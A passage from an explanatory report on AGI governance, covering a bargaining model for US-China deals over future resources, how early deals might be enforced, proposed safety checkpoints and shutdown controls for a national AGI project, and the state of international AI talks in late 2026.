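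½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the value of 100 units for certain. An even split would give each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the United States has probability *p* of winning, it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10⁴ᵖ, and China any amount above 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. The surplus that a deal creates is 10,000 minus the sum of these two minimums.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
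|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

When the winner is certain, no surplus is left. An even split is acceptable to both sides only while each has a roughly 8 to 92 percent chance of winning.

Suppose the odds are even today, but everyone knows that next year one side will be a 90 percent favourite. Waiting until next year would cut the surplus from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. The paper proves that, whatever the starting odds, the expected surplus cannot rise over time if both sides share the same information and update on it rationally.

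The paper finds that if the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, the weaker side does better by agreeing now than by waiting for its luck to change, while the leader has a reason to hold out. The weaker side can get the leader to agree now by offering it a larger share.

The land planner in the earlier example gained by waiting because information only improved the later choice, whereas here it also destroys the chance of a bargain. By dividing the world between two powers, an early deal would also keep some of the outside comparison and competition that a singleton lacks.

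The result depends heavily on the logarithmic assumption. If both governments valued every unit equally, the even gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than the even split, so neither would want a deal. A leader determined to shape the whole world might think that way. Under the logarithmic assumption, the deal can survive considerable overconfidence. Even if each government believed it had a 90 percent chance of winning, each would demand only 3,981 units, so both would still prefer the 5,000 from an even split.

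### Enforcing and limiting early deals

A country confident of winning would have a strong reason to break the deal, and threats to its reputation or trade would mean little if it was about to dominate the world. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in step and respond to small violations before they became large ones. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, neither can win by a single violation, and both care enough about future cooperation. American and Soviet arms treaties used satellites and inspections to monitor each side, though a decisive advance in AI might be easier to hide than a missile. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences so that both countries stayed vulnerable to attack.

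The paper also considers AI systems that would punish violations automatically, or an army run by AI that the two powers design together. Either would depend on rivals trusting untested AI enforcement.

A more modest deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources were worth. But whichever side is stronger when a fixed-term deal expires will demand better terms, and if both sides expect this, they may race to be the stronger one. The deal could then break down long before it expired.

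The expiry date in MacAskill's treaty helps founders correct mistakes, but it can remove a weaker party's protection just when that party needs it. Founders could instead let rules about deploying AI or using space lapse after a few years, while keeping voting shares and the physical safeguards in force until the members agreed on a replacement. This would protect the weaker members but might also preserve an outdated distribution of power, as the UN Charter has done.

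Early deals may also be unwise. The paper covers private bargains as well, such as one person insuring another against missing out on future wealth from space, or two people betting money on which moral theory later proves correct. People who sign these may later realize they misjudged what they were giving up. When the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

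Forethought proposes that parties might have to show that they understand a deal, and that a later court or AI arbiter could cancel one that was clearly foolish given what people knew when they made it. A party would not escape a deal merely because it lost. Forethought also proposes capping the share of future resources that anyone can stake, perhaps at 10 percent.

A limited deal could also suit governments. Suppose the United States and China promised only that the loser would receive 1,000 of the 10,000 units. If each were equally likely to win, the prospect of getting either 9,000 or 1,000 units would be worth as much to it as a certain 3,000, under the same logarithmic assumption. That is thirty times the value of the race without a deal, and it leaves most of the future undivided. The winner would still have to keep its promise, but it would gain less by breaking it than under an even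 split.

### A national project with stronger brakes

The United States might build AGI alone. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how the government could make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist. She wants the project to "maintain optionality", meaning that its leaders should remain able to abandon the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely.

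Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. To pass a major checkpoint, such as starting to train a model or giving it access to more computer systems, engineers would have to show a board of technical experts why this was safe. A supermajority of the board would have to approve passing a checkpoint or resuming training after a pause, so the project would stay stopped if the board could not agree.

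MacAskill's treaty requires two thirds of the votes to deploy a model or adopt the project's general safety policy, but it does not list individual training runs among the major decisions. The United States could approve any run that complies with that policy using its ordinary majority. The project's founders could adopt Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints without changing the rest of the treaty.

Her design has no expiry date, and it relies on one government to restrain itself. Congress would grant the board's legal powers and could revoke them, and no foreign country would have a vote. She recognises that a centralized project could concentrate power dangerously but leaves that problem outside her report. Her main provision for other countries is research into how to verify an agreement to limit AI, so that the United States could still make such an agreement if it decided to stop.

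The two designs also conflict over shutdown controls. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres cut off from outside networks for security, so even the President would have to order a halt through a designated person on site. MacAskill wants the leaders of eight other countries to be able to shut down data centres in the United States. Those leaders might need trusted staff inside the buildings, and an American government planning to seize the project could remove those staff first.

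### Where talks stand in December 2026

No government is negotiating anything like MacAskill's treaty. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump said that the United States was ahead by at least a year and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters. Forethought's model predicts that a leader may behave this way, although it also implies that the leader could get very good terms now.

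The dialogue was to cover AI testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* attributes this account to Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

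Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI, and his administration has instead made a safety agreement with American companies. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have promised to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. The agreement gives other countries no say in what the companies build.

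On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within the next year, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*). By the close of the summit, the call was for states to "begin discussions" (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

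Governments could change or ignore a framework of this kind, so it would be much easier to correct than a world authority, but it would also do little to restrain a project that was already far ahead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the deadline will pass to his successor, whom UN members had not yet chosen when he spoke.
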